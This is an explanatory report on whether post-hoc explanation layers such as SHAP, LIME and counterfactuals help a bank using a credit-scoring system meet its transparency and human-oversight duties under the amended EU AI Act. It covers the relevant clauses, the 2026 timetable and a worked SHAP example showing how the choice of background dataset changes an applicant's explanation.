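# Explanation layers and the EU AI Act: whether they help deployers meet transparency and oversight duties, and how auditors could verify them

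## What an explanation layer is, who is responsible for it, and when the rules apply

An explanation layer is software added to an AI system to explain the system's outputs. It does not make the predictions itself. For example, if a bank's credit model scores a loan applicant as too risky, the layer might list the factors that weighed most in the score, show what would have changed the result, or explain the score in a few sentences.

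Such software now has a legal use in the European Union. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices and sets the strictest requirements for permitted systems that it classes as "high-risk", which include credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, gives as one reason for the law that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, and so cannot easily tell whether it put someone at an unfair disadvantage.

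Companies that use high-risk systems hear that an explanation layer will help them comply with the EU AI Act. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) make a more careful claim in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. They propose attaching a card to each explanation that states what the reader may and may not conclude from it, and argue that these cards might offer "a practical way to operationalize some provisions" of the Act. They think cards are needed because popular explanation methods can be uninformative about complex models, and readers without expert knowledge tend to misinterpret the explanations. If they are right, a bank that buys an explanation layer and switches it on still has to do most of the work of complying.

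### Where the layer sits

For example, a bank might buy a credit-scoring system from a software vendor and use it for consumer loans. The bank's software turns an applicant's form and account history into a row of numbers, *x*, with one entry for each feature, such as age, income or balance. The model is a function *f*, fitted to past loans, that turns the row into a score *f(x)*. The bank compares the score with a threshold *t*, and the system recommends refusal if *f(x)* is below *t*.

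The layer then typically sends the model many altered versions of the applicant's row and computes an explanation from the resulting scores. Specialists call this a post-hoc explanation because a separate method produces it after the prediction.

Many layers produce feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its share in the output. The best-known attribution, the SHAP value, averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features can be revealed, and compares the input with a set of reference cases called the background dataset. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received the other decision. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a bank's model refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in a current account. The counterfactual is the same person with $14,000 in the account.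 Other layers use a language model to write reasons in sentences, working from attribution scores or directly from the application.

Remove the layer and every applicant keeps the same score. This makes a layer easy to add to a finished product. It also means that nothing in the construction forces the explanation to agree with the model. How closely an explanation matches what actually drove the output is its faithfulness, and the bank has to test for it, because an unfaithful explanation can look just as plausible on the screen. (A model simple enough to read, such as a short table of points for income and past arrears, may need no layer, since the table already contains the reasons.)

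The explanation can then go to several readers, and a layer that serves one of them well can easily fail another. The overseer is a loan officer whom the bank assigns to watch the system and override it where needed. This officer has to decide within minutes whether to trust the score. The applicant, whom the Act calls the affected person, may want to know whether earning more would be enough to get the loan. A copy should also go into the bank's records. An auditor who opens the file a year later will want to recompute the explanation, which requires the input, the model version and the background dataset as well as the chart.

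### Three meanings of transparency

In discussions of the Act, "transparency" can mean documentation of a system, an explanation of one output, or notice that AI is in use. A bank can have any one of these without the others.

Documentation describes the system as a whole. The vendor writes it for a version of the product, so it is the same for every loan applicant. It includes the Act's "instructions for use", the information a provider gives a deployer about a system's intended purpose and proper use. An explanation layer produces explanations of individual outputs, such as one applicant's score. Article 86 of the Act gives affected persons a right to an explanation under certain conditions. Notice means informing people that they are dealing with AI, and it need not include any reasons.

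Notice causes most of the confusion, because Article 50 has "transparency" in its heading and its rules already apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out four duties under that article. Providers must design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form. Deployers must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and must label deep fakes and certain published texts.

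Little of this applies to the scoring system. The European Commission's guidelines exclude back-end decision support from the rule on interactive systems if the user only sees an output and cannot interact with the system directly. A screen that displays a score with a bar chart of SHAP values fits that description. If the screen also has a chat window where the loan officer can question the score, the product begins to resemble the finance chatbots that the Commission lists as covered. The provider would then have to notify users that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant user. An explanation layer that uses a language model to write its reasons also generates synthetic text, so the marking duty may apply too, with exceptions for uses such as standard editing.

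Applicants will get a different notice under Article 26(11), which requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. The European Commission treats this duty as complementary to Article 50 because the information differs, and it allows a company to combine the two in one notification. It also warns that meeting Article 50 does not replace any other duty under the Act, so a bank that tells customers they are talking to a chatbot must still meet any duty to explain its refusals.

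### Provider, deployer and the builder of the layer

The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers, both defined in Article 3. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definitions with the changes marked. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. So the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

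The bank is still a deployer even if it cannot see inside the model. According to the European Commission, authority over a system means responsibility for the decision to use it and for how it is used, and does not necessarily require technical control. The loan officers who use the scores under the bank's instructions are not deployers themselves.

The scoring system is high-risk because point 5(b) of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, covers systems meant to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), this point has drawn much of the financial sector's attention because banks must now comply with the Act on top of the stringent rules they already follow for such models. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. The law firm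 William Fry reads them to mean that a system that evaluates creditworthiness stays high-risk whatever other functions it has, so a vendor cannot take its product out of the category by adding an explanation screen.

The layer's own status is less clear. If it comes as part of the scoring product, the natural reading is that it is a component of a high-risk system. A layer sold separately does not itself evaluate anyone's creditworthiness. If it only computes SHAP values, it may not meet the definition of an AI system, which requires software to infer how to generate its outputs. A language model that writes reasons is much more likely to meet it. Much then depends on who built the layer and what they had access to.

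A vendor that builds its own layer has the model file, the code and usually the training data. It can use methods that exploit the model's internal structure, make an informed choice of background dataset, and test explanations against the model as often as it likes. It also has to be careful what it promises, because Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional and sales materials. A brochure that offers explanations "for human oversight" therefore helps define the use for which the vendor is responsible.

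A specialist firm may instead supply the layer, either to the vendor before the sale or to the bank afterwards. The firm normally gets query access, which means it can send the model an input and receive a score but can't see how the model produced it. That is enough for model-agnostic methods, which need only inputs and outputs, and Günther and colleagues attribute SHAP's popularity partly to this. Where the firm supplies the vendor, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement on the information and technical access that the vendor needs. The European Union added breaches of that article to the list of finable offences in July.

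The bank can also build a layer itself with free software. It knows its threshold, applicants and loan officers better than any supplier does, but it often has the least access to the model. Some contracts allow the bank to send test queries, while others give it only a log of past applications and their scores. From the log alone, it cannot find out what score a changed application would have received. It can train a substitute model to imitate the logged scores and explain the substitute, but that explanation may be wrong about the vendor's model where the two models differ.

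A bank that adds its own layer should also check that it has not made a "substantial modification". Under the Act, this is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements) and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 25, a deployer that makes such a change to a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. A new conformity assessment may also be necessary, according to the European Commission's published answers to companies' questions. Software that only reads scores seems unlikely to qualify. Software that reorders the officer's queue or hides some of the vendor's warnings is a less certain case, because it could affect human oversight, which is one of the high-risk requirements.

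### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

Under the original Act, the rules for Annex III systems were to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline. The European Union says in the recitals that it delayed the rules because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were not ready in time. The law now sets the following dates.

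| Date | What starts or ends | Relevance to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 duties start | Notice in customer chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Transition ends for marking synthetic content, for generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Older tools that write text |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for Annex III systems | The credit-scoring system, including the bank's duties as deployer |
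| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | None |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | None for a private bank |

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in another chapter, so the date it applies from is a separate question.

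Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay for high-risk systems, but that chatbot disclosure would still apply from August. Clancy described disclosure as a duty of deployers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it falls on the provider, who must build the notice into the system. A bank that develops a chatbot in-house and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer, so it has the duty under either reading.

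Many web pages still show the old dates. The quickest way to spot them is to check point (c) of Article 113. The current version has separate sub-points for Annex III and Annex I systems, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The superseded version has a single line about Article 6(1) with the date 2 August 2027. activeMind.legal's *Article 113* still had that line in August 2026, after the amendment.

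Not every scoring system in use on 2 December 2027 will come under the Act's high-risk rules that day. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market by then comes under those rules only if its design later changes significantly. According to recital 39, a system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model is. If the vendor sold its first copy in 2026 and the bank buys the same product in 2029, the bank's copy is exempt as long as the design stays the same. The exemption covers all "operators", a term that includes deployers, so neither the vendor nor the bank has high-risk duties for that copy.

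Recital 39 contains no test for a significant change. Adding an explanation layer might count as one because, although the scores stay the same, the overseer now works from different information. A vendor with an older product could therefore reasonably hesitate to add a layer, which would work against the law's aim of making these systems easier to understand. However, the exemption does not cover Article 50. If the product includes a chatbot, the provider has had to give users a notice since 2 August 2026, whatever the product's age.

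## What the Act asks of deployers, clause by clause

For a credit-scoring system that comes under the high-risk rules on 2 December 2027, four articles contain most of the duties related to explanations. Articles 13 and 14 govern how the vendor builds and documents the system, and Articles 26 and 27 govern how the bank uses it. The word "explain" appears only once in them, in a clause about what the vendor's instructions must describe. Within these articles, the July amendment by the European Parliament and Council changed just the last two paragraphs of Article 27, so commentary from 2024 and 2025 on the other three is out of date only in its deadlines.

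### What the vendor must build and document

Article 13(1) requires the vendor, as provider, to design the system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for the bank, as deployer, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. How much transparency is enough depends on both parties' duties under Section 3 of the same chapter, which includes Article 26. The consolidated text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 13*, prescribes no technique. Whether it implies an explanation of each output is disputed.

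Article 13(3) sets the minimum contents of the instructions for use. Point (b)(iv) requires the vendor to describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. If the product has a screen of SHAP values, the instructions must describe what it can do. If it has no such screen, the vendor has nothing to describe, and the clause does not by itself oblige anyone to build one.

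Point (b)(vii), also qualified by "where applicable", covers information that enables the bank to interpret the output and use it appropriately. For a credit score, this could be a table showing how many past applicants with each score defaulted. The table is the same for every applicant, so the vendor can supply it without explaining individual scores. If the product includes explanations, the clause plausibly extends to guidance on reading them, since a loan officer can also misread an explanation such as a bar chart. The explanation cards proposed by Günther and colleagues would fit this clause because they make the provider responsible for stating what a reader can conclude.

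Point (d) requires a description of the human oversight measures, including the technical measures that help the deployer interpret outputs. It has no "where applicable", so every high-risk system needs this description, and an explanation layer that the vendor offers as an oversight tool belongs in it. Point (f) requires a description, where relevant, of how the bank can collect, store and interpret the system's logs. Explanations are irrelevant to that duty, but a bank will need the logs if it wants to reproduce an explanation later.

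Other entries in the list may be more useful to a loan officer than any explanation. The vendor must state the level of accuracy the bank can expect and, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people. A chart of one applicant's SHAP values doesn't show how often the model is wrong for applicants under 25.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 also binds the provider first. The provider must deliver the system in a way that enables the people the bank assigns to oversight to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission's *Article 14* lists them in points (a) to (e) of paragraph 4.

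Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. They can do this mostly with documentation and statistics, but explanations can help. For example, an officer who notices that the same minor feature dominates twenty refusals in a row might suspect a data fault.

Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Overseers must be able to stay aware of it, particularly when a system gives recommendations to human decision-makers, as the scoring system does. The clause doesn't require explanations of outputs, and a vendor can't assume that adding them will help, because a plausible explanation may make an officer more inclined to accept a wrong score.

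Sellers of explanation layers have most reason to quote point (c), which requires that overseers be able to correctly interpret the output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The wording gives these sellers only limited support, because tools are just an example of what to take into account and "available" leaves open whether anyone has to supply them. "Correctly" also sets a demanding standard. If a layer gives officers a wrong view of why the model refused someone, it counts against the vendor under this clause.

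Point (d) requires that overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation. An explanation may give the officer grounds for an override, but a working override function and the authority to use it matter more. Point (e) requires a way to interrupt the system, such as a stop button, and explanations are irrelevant to that requirement. Paragraph 5 requires two people to verify a result only for remote biometric identification, so a single loan officer can oversee a credit decision.

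Article 14(3) lets the vendor choose whether to build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, identify measures before the sale that are suitable for the bank to implement, or do both. A vendor could therefore sell a scoring system without an explanation layer and specify in the instructions what kind the bank should add.

### Does "sufficiently transparent" mean explained?

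The case for reading an explanation duty into Article 13(1) is that banks use outputs one at a time, and general documentation may not enable an officer to interpret a particular score that looks wrong. The article's structure supports this reading, because paragraph 1 requires transparency in the system's design and a separate paragraph covers the instructions for use. If a good manual were always enough, paragraph 1 would add very little. Its link to the deployer's duties also supports this reading, because the bank has to assign competent overseers, who under Article 14 should be able to interpret outputs correctly and override them in individual cases.

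The opposite case is that good instructions can suffice. "Sufficiently" and "an appropriate type and degree" leave the amount of transparency open. More importantly, point (b)(iv) asks for a description of explanatory capabilities only "where applicable". If every high-risk system had to explain its outputs, there would always be a capability to describe and the qualifier would be pointless. (A defender of the explanation duty can reply that the qualifier exempts models simple enough to read without help.)

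Article 86 also supports this side. It expressly provides for explanations of individual decisions, which suggests that the legislators knew how to write such a duty when they wanted one. Article 86 is also outside Section 3, so Article 13(1) does not expressly require the vendor's transparency to cover it. The bank may therefore owe an applicant an explanation that its vendor has no express duty to make possible.

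Commentators have not settled the question. *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) describes a 2023 paper by Panigutti and colleagues, written before the Act's adoption, as an interdisciplinary analysis that found persistent limits in explanation techniques. That paper used AI-based exam proctoring to illustrate how transparency and human oversight could work even where decisions were not inherently interpretable. This is closer to the view that a vendor can comply by several routes. Other scholars study the Act's requirements together with those of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and Günther and colleagues place Nannini (2024) among them. The combination matters because a bank can owe an applicant reasons under other provisions, whatever Article 13 requires of the vendor.

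Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, divide the duties into three layers: technical documentation, instructions for use, and explanations to affected persons. They place human oversight measures and guidance on interpreting outputs in the instructions layer, under Articles 13 and 14. Explanations of a system's role in a decision come under Article 86. This division fits the view that Article 13 is mainly about instructions, but they still consider explanation methods useful for meeting the Act's requirements and try to measure how useful each one is.

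To do so, they rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability, then weighted the ratings by what each article seems to require. SHAP scored 5 both for including only features that influence the output and for not missing any. Those scores are for exact SHAP values, and common approximations can do worse. LIME, an older method that fits a simple model around one case, scored no higher than 3 on any property. DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, scored 1 for stability.

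These ratings are a rough guide at best. ChatGPT proposed the initial numbers, and the three researchers then revised all of them by comparing the methods in the literature, without running the methods on a credit model. Their 4 for SHAP's stability is hard to reconcile with Günther and colleagues' finding that SHAP values can be too unstable to be informative about complex functions. Sovrano and colleagues warn against treating a compliance score as proof of legal compliance, so a vendor cannot satisfy Article 13 by pointing to a well-rated method.

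Similarly, the appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, maps explainability techniques to Article 13(1) and Article 13(3)(b)(iv), (b)(vii) and (d), but presents them as one of several engineering practices that can help a provider comply.

Practitioners mostly complain that they cannot tell what would satisfy the Act. Between December 2024 and March 2025, Dhaini and colleagues contacted 50 people in law, policy and AI development and interviewed the eight who were interested. One interviewee objected that the Act "does not specify what exactly counts as transparent or interpretable". Another called tools like SHAP too technical for most end users, and several expected companies to adopt superficial explanations just to meet the rules. Two argued that interpretability reduces accuracy. That objection applies to replacing a complex model with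 a simpler one, but not to adding a post-hoc layer, which leaves the model's scores unchanged.

Eight volunteers, only one of them a legal expert, can't show how widespread these views are or settle what the article means. But their worry about superficial compliance is reasonable, because adding a chart costs a vendor unsure of the law's requirements much less than testing whether officers understand it.

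On the text alone, the case for instructions seems somewhat stronger, mainly because of "where applicable". But a manual is not necessarily enough for every vendor, because Article 13(1) requires that the bank be able to interpret the output. A manual may achieve this for a points table with eight entries. If the model combines several hundred features, an officer who is surprised by a refusal will probably need information about that specific case. An explanation is the obvious way to provide it, but only if it is faithful to the model.

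### What the bank itself owes

Article 26 contains the deployer's main duties, and none of its paragraphs requires the bank to explain an output. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an adviser's account of the gaps in companies' preparations for it. The first misconception the adviser lists is that compliance is "the vendor's job".

Under paragraph 1, as given in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the bank must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions. This can indirectly make an explanation layer compulsory. If the vendor's instructions require officers to consult the explanation before confirming a refusal, a bank that hides the explanation to save time is not following them. Paragraph 3 leaves the bank free to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures.

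Paragraph 2 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The July amendment may cause confusion here because it softened the separate AI literacy duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee any particular level. Article 26(2) contains no such limit. An explanation layer may also add to the training officers need, because someone who sees SHAP values has to know what they mean as well as what the score means.

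Paragraph 4 requires the bank to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, to the extent that it controls them. The paragraph does not require explanations, but they can help the bank diagnose problems with the data. For example, the bank might use them to discover that its software enters missing incomes as zero and that these zeros are leading to refusals.

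Under paragraph 5, the bank must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and inform the provider where relevant. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use. A bank subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfils "the monitoring obligation" by complying with those rules. The natural reading is that this covers only routine monitoring, so the bank must still report risks and suspend use, although the same subparagraph contains all these duties.

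The bank must also report serious incidents immediately. The definition of a serious incident, reproduced by Osborne Clarke, includes infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in lending could qualify even without physical harm. Explanations might help a bank notice a pattern of discrimination, but they are a poor substitute for comparing outcomes between groups, because a model can disadvantage a group through many features that each look harmless.

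Two paragraphs require notices. Under paragraph 7, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, if the workers will be "subject to" the system. The scoring system evaluates applicants, so it is unclear whether the loan officers are subject to it. The argument that they are is stronger if the bank uses the layer's records to assess how often each officer overrides a score. One standard sentence could be enough for the notice to applicants under paragraph 11.

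The bank must also keep the logs that are under its control and cooperate with the authorities. If it has to carry out a data protection impact assessment, it must use the information the vendor supplied under Article 13.

### The impact assessment and the notices

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. These include public bodies and every deployer of a credit-scoring system under point 5(b) of Annex III, including private banks. The European Commission's *Recital 96* also mentions banking entities explicitly. Summaries often mention only public bodies, as does the introduction to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, although the article reproduced below it covers credit-scoring deployers too.

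The bank has to describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It must identify specific risks of harm to those groups, describe its human oversight, and plan what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a template that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, has to develop.

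The assessment does not require the bank to explain individual outputs. But the bank must take the vendor's Article 13 information into account when it identifies risks, and must describe oversight according to the instructions for use. If the vendor provides little detail in those instructions, the assessment will therefore lack detail too. If the bank adds an explanation layer after the first use and this changes its oversight, it must also update the assessment.

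Since July, a bank writing its fundamental rights impact assessment can cross-refer to its data protection impact assessment, or copy the relevant part, for any point already covered there. The European Commission's *Article 27* still showed the earlier wording of this rule, under which the two assessments complement each other.

Article 50 adds nothing on explanations, because its notices and labels concern only the presence of AI.

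### What a bank's own layer cannot repair

If the vendor delivers an opaque system with a poor manual and the bank adds its own explanation layer, the officers may be better off, but the vendor is still in breach. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements. Article 14(3) lets the provider leave oversight measures for the deployer to implement, but Article 13 has no such option.

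The bank also lacks some information that no explanation layer can supply. If the model's most influential input is a field called "behaviour index 7", the bank can measure the field's influence exactly and still be unable to tell an applicant what the field means. The bank cannot learn from test queries where the training data came from or which weaknesses the vendor already knows about. It can estimate error rates from its own loans, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

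Article 25(4) is of limited help to the bank because the written agreement it requires is between the provider and its suppliers. The European Commission's *Article 25* also exempts free and open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models, so a vendor that builds its layer on a free SHAP library cannot demand such an agreement from the library's maintainers. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, but these are also for contracts between providers and their suppliers. A bank that wants to send test queries, or to know which background dataset the vendor used, should negotiate for this before signing.

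The bank would have a stronger statutory claim to access if it became the provider. Under Article 25(2), which the July amendment expanded, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, but a credit-scoring vendor can hardly rely on this exemption because its product is high-risk from the start. Trade secrets remain protected.

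Few banks will want to become a provider just to gain access. The provider duties that Eduverse reproduces include a quality management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment, CE marking and registration. The question is therefore whether a bank could accidentally become a provider by adding an explanation layer.

A separate display that only reads the scores is probably not a substantial modification, but a cautious lawyer could object that the layer exists to change how overseers interpret the output. The definition covers unplanned changes that affect compliance and does not require the effect to be harmful. The objection is stronger if the bank builds the layer into the vendor's interface.

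A change to the intended purpose also counts, and it is easier to recognise. If the vendor sold the system to support loan officers and the bank uses the layer's text to send automatic refusals, the bank has probably changed the intended purpose. Under Article 25(1)(a), a deployer also becomes the provider of a high-risk system already on the market if it puts its own name or trademark on it, although the parties can allocate the duties differently by contract. A bank that shows the score and the explanations on a screen with its own logo should check whether this rule applies.

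The safest course is to involve the vendor early. Article 13(3)(c) requires the instructions to list any changes the vendor determined in advance at the time of the conformity assessment. If the list includes a customer-built explanation layer of a specified kind, the bank has good evidence that the vendor foresaw its layer.

### The Commission's guidance so far

The European Commission's guidance on high-risk systems does not yet settle what Article 13 requires. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the general part of the package published in May, cover only whether a system is high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) that guidance on complying with the obligations would follow separately.

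Under the draft, human involvement does not change a system's classification, so a bank's scoring system stays high-risk even if a loan officer makes every final decision. Article 14(4)(b) of the Act supports this position, since it refers to high-risk systems that provide recommendations for people to decide on.

The Commission extended the consultation on the draft guidelines from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy. It does not appear to have published one by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach. National agencies have begun to issue their own compliance guidance. Spain's AI agency,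 AESIA, for example, has published a guideline on human oversight under Article 14.

### The duties in one table

The last column shows what role an explanation of a single output plays in meeting each duty. If a duty has no named recipient, the bank is accountable to the market surveillance authority for meeting it.

| Clause | Who owes it, and to whom | Duty | Explanation of a single output |
|---|---|---|---|
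| 13(1) | Vendor to bank | Design the system so that the bank can interpret outputs | In dispute; often useful for complex models |
| 13(3)(b)(iv) | Vendor to bank | Describe any explanatory capabilities | Not required; if the product offers it, the vendor must describe it |
| 13(3)(b)(vii) | Vendor to bank | Give information for interpreting outputs, where applicable | Useful |
| 13(3)(d) | Vendor to bank | Describe oversight measures, including interpretation aids | Useful |
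| 13(3)(f) | Vendor to bank | Describe how to collect and read logs, where relevant | Irrelevant |
| 14(4)(a) | Vendor to bank's overseers | Enable them to understand limits and spot anomalies | Useful |
| 14(4)(b) | Vendor to bank's overseers | Enable them to stay aware of automation bias | Not required; could help or harm |
| 14(4)(c) | Vendor to bank's overseers | Enable them to interpret outputs correctly | Useful if faithful; not expressly required |
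| 14(4)(d) | Vendor to bank's overseers | Enable them to disregard or override an output | Useful |
| 14(4)(e) | Vendor to bank's overseers | Enable them to stop the system | Irrelevant |
| 26(1) | Bank | Follow the instructions for use | Required only if the instructions call for it |
| 26(2) | Bank | Assign competent overseers with authority and support | Not required; adds to training needs |
| 26(4) | Bank | Ensure suitable input data, as far as it controls them | Useful as a check |
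| 26(5) | Bank; reports to vendor and authority | Monitor, report risks and incidents, suspend use if necessary | Useful as a supplement |
| 26(7) | Bank to affected workers and their representatives | Inform them before workplace use | Irrelevant |
| 26(11) | Bank to applicants | Inform them that the system is in use | Irrelevant |
| 27 | Bank; sends results to authority | Assess the impact on fundamental rights | Not required; the layer may form part of the oversight described |
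| 50 | Vendor or bank, depending on the tool, to people exposed to it | Disclose AI use; mark or label certain content | Irrelevant |

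## How feature scores and counterfactuals are computed, and what can be concluded from them

Many of these duties depend on whether a loan officer can draw correct conclusions from an explanation, which depends on how the explanation layer computed it. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search. All three run the model on altered versions of the applicant's data, but they alter the data in different ways and so support different conclusions.

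### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". For one applicant only, it replaces the complicated model *f* with a simple model *g* that a person can read, normally a weighted sum of a few features. The layer draws altered versions of the applicant's row, gets a score for each from *f*, and counts the versions closest to the applicant most heavily. It then picks the *g* that minimises

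L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the weighted squared difference between the two models' scores, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a cap on the number of features. The feature weights in *g* are the explanation.

If *f* changes erratically even close to the applicant, no weighted sum can approximate it well there, and Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation of this kind may not exist. The layer can still measure how well *g* reproduces the scores of the altered versions and show the user the result. Someone also has to decide how quickly the weighting falls off with distance. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME makes such choices by rule of thumb, so its feature weights may not add up to the score.

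### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between an applicant's score and the average score in the background dataset.

Suppose the layer has revealed a set *J* of the applicant's features. Let *v(J)* be the average score when those features have the applicant's values and the layer fills in the rest from the background dataset. With *d* features in total, the SHAP value of feature *j* is

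φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

where the sum runs over every set *J* that does not contain *j*. The second bracket is the change in the average score when the layer reveals *j* after the features in *J*. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before *j*. The formula thus averages over all orders, and the values of all features add up to the applicant's score minus the background average.

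Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only division that adds up in this way, gives nothing to absent features, and never lowers a feature's value when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Vendors can fairly cite this as an advantage over LIME. But the division is unique only for a given *v*, and *v* depends on the background dataset.

The number of feature sets doubles with each additional feature, so layers usually estimate SHAP values by sampling or use shortcuts that suit a particular type of model. Lundberg and Lee's original definition fills in the missing features with values that tend to occur with the known ones. The version in common use ignores these links and can score people who could not exist, such as someone with the applicant's card balance, another customer's credit limit, and a utilisation rate that fits neither. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for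 Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) avoids this mismatch by swapping the three fields as a block.

### One applicant, two correct explanations

A model with two features is small enough to work through by hand. Let *I* be 1 if the applicant has a stable income and 0 otherwise, and let *S* be 1 if the applicant has savings and 0 otherwise. The score is

f = 30 + 20I + 10S + 20IS

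and the bank requires 60 for a loan. The last term is an interaction, which gives 20 extra points only to people who have both. People with neither score 30, those with savings alone score 40, those with a stable income alone score 50, and those with both score 80. Only the last group gets a loan. The applicant has a stable income but no savings, scores 50, and gets a refusal.

The bank could compare this applicant with the whole population, in which all four combinations are equally likely, or only with approved customers, who all have both features. The choice changes the average scores *v(J)*.

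| Features revealed | Background: whole population | Background: approved customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 80 |
| Income | 65 | 80 |
| Savings | 40 | 50 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |

The first comparison is with the whole population, whose average is 50. If the layer reveals income first, the average rises from 50 to 65, so income gets +15. Revealing savings then lowers it to 50, so savings get −15. In the other order, savings lower the average from 50 to 40 (−10) and income raises it back to 50 (+10). Averaged over the two orders, income gets +12.5 and savings get −12.5. These sum to 0, which is the applicant's 50 minus the population average of 50.

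With approved customers as the background, revealing the applicant's income doesn't change the average in either order, because approved customers also have a stable income. Revealing the applicant's savings lowers the average by 30 in both orders. Income therefore gets 0 and savings get −30, which add up to the applicant's 50 minus the approved customers' average of 80.

Both calculations are correct. The first shows that, compared with people in general, the stable income helped this applicant as much as the lack of savings hurt. The second shows that the lack of savings accounts for the whole gap between the applicant and people who got a loan. An officer who saw only the second chart might wrongly conclude that the model ignores income.

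If the applicant acquires savings, the score rises by 30, to 80. The second explanation gives exactly this increase, because savings are the only difference between the applicant and the approved customers. Someone who read the first explanation as a list of points the applicant could regain would wrongly expect a rise of 12.5, to 62.5, which happens to be enough for the loan. If LIME sampled all four combinations, it would give savings a weight of 20 when every combination counts equally, and close to 30 when only the nearest ones count.

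### How much the background matters in credit scoring

Sudjianto and Burakov used simulated credit records to measure the effect of the background. They trained a boosted-tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with a background of 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen first at random and then for their similarity to the applicant according to the model. This switch changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. The model's errors mattered far less, since replacing the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

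One of their applicants had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available credit. Compared with the random group, late payment was by far the main reason, and credit use counted very slightly in the applicant's favour. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, but they used only 27% of their credit on average, so credit use became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. They also point out that a lender could defend either comparison, because the US rules on credit refusals (Regulation B and its official interpretations) describe comparisons both with people who narrowly passed and with all applicants.

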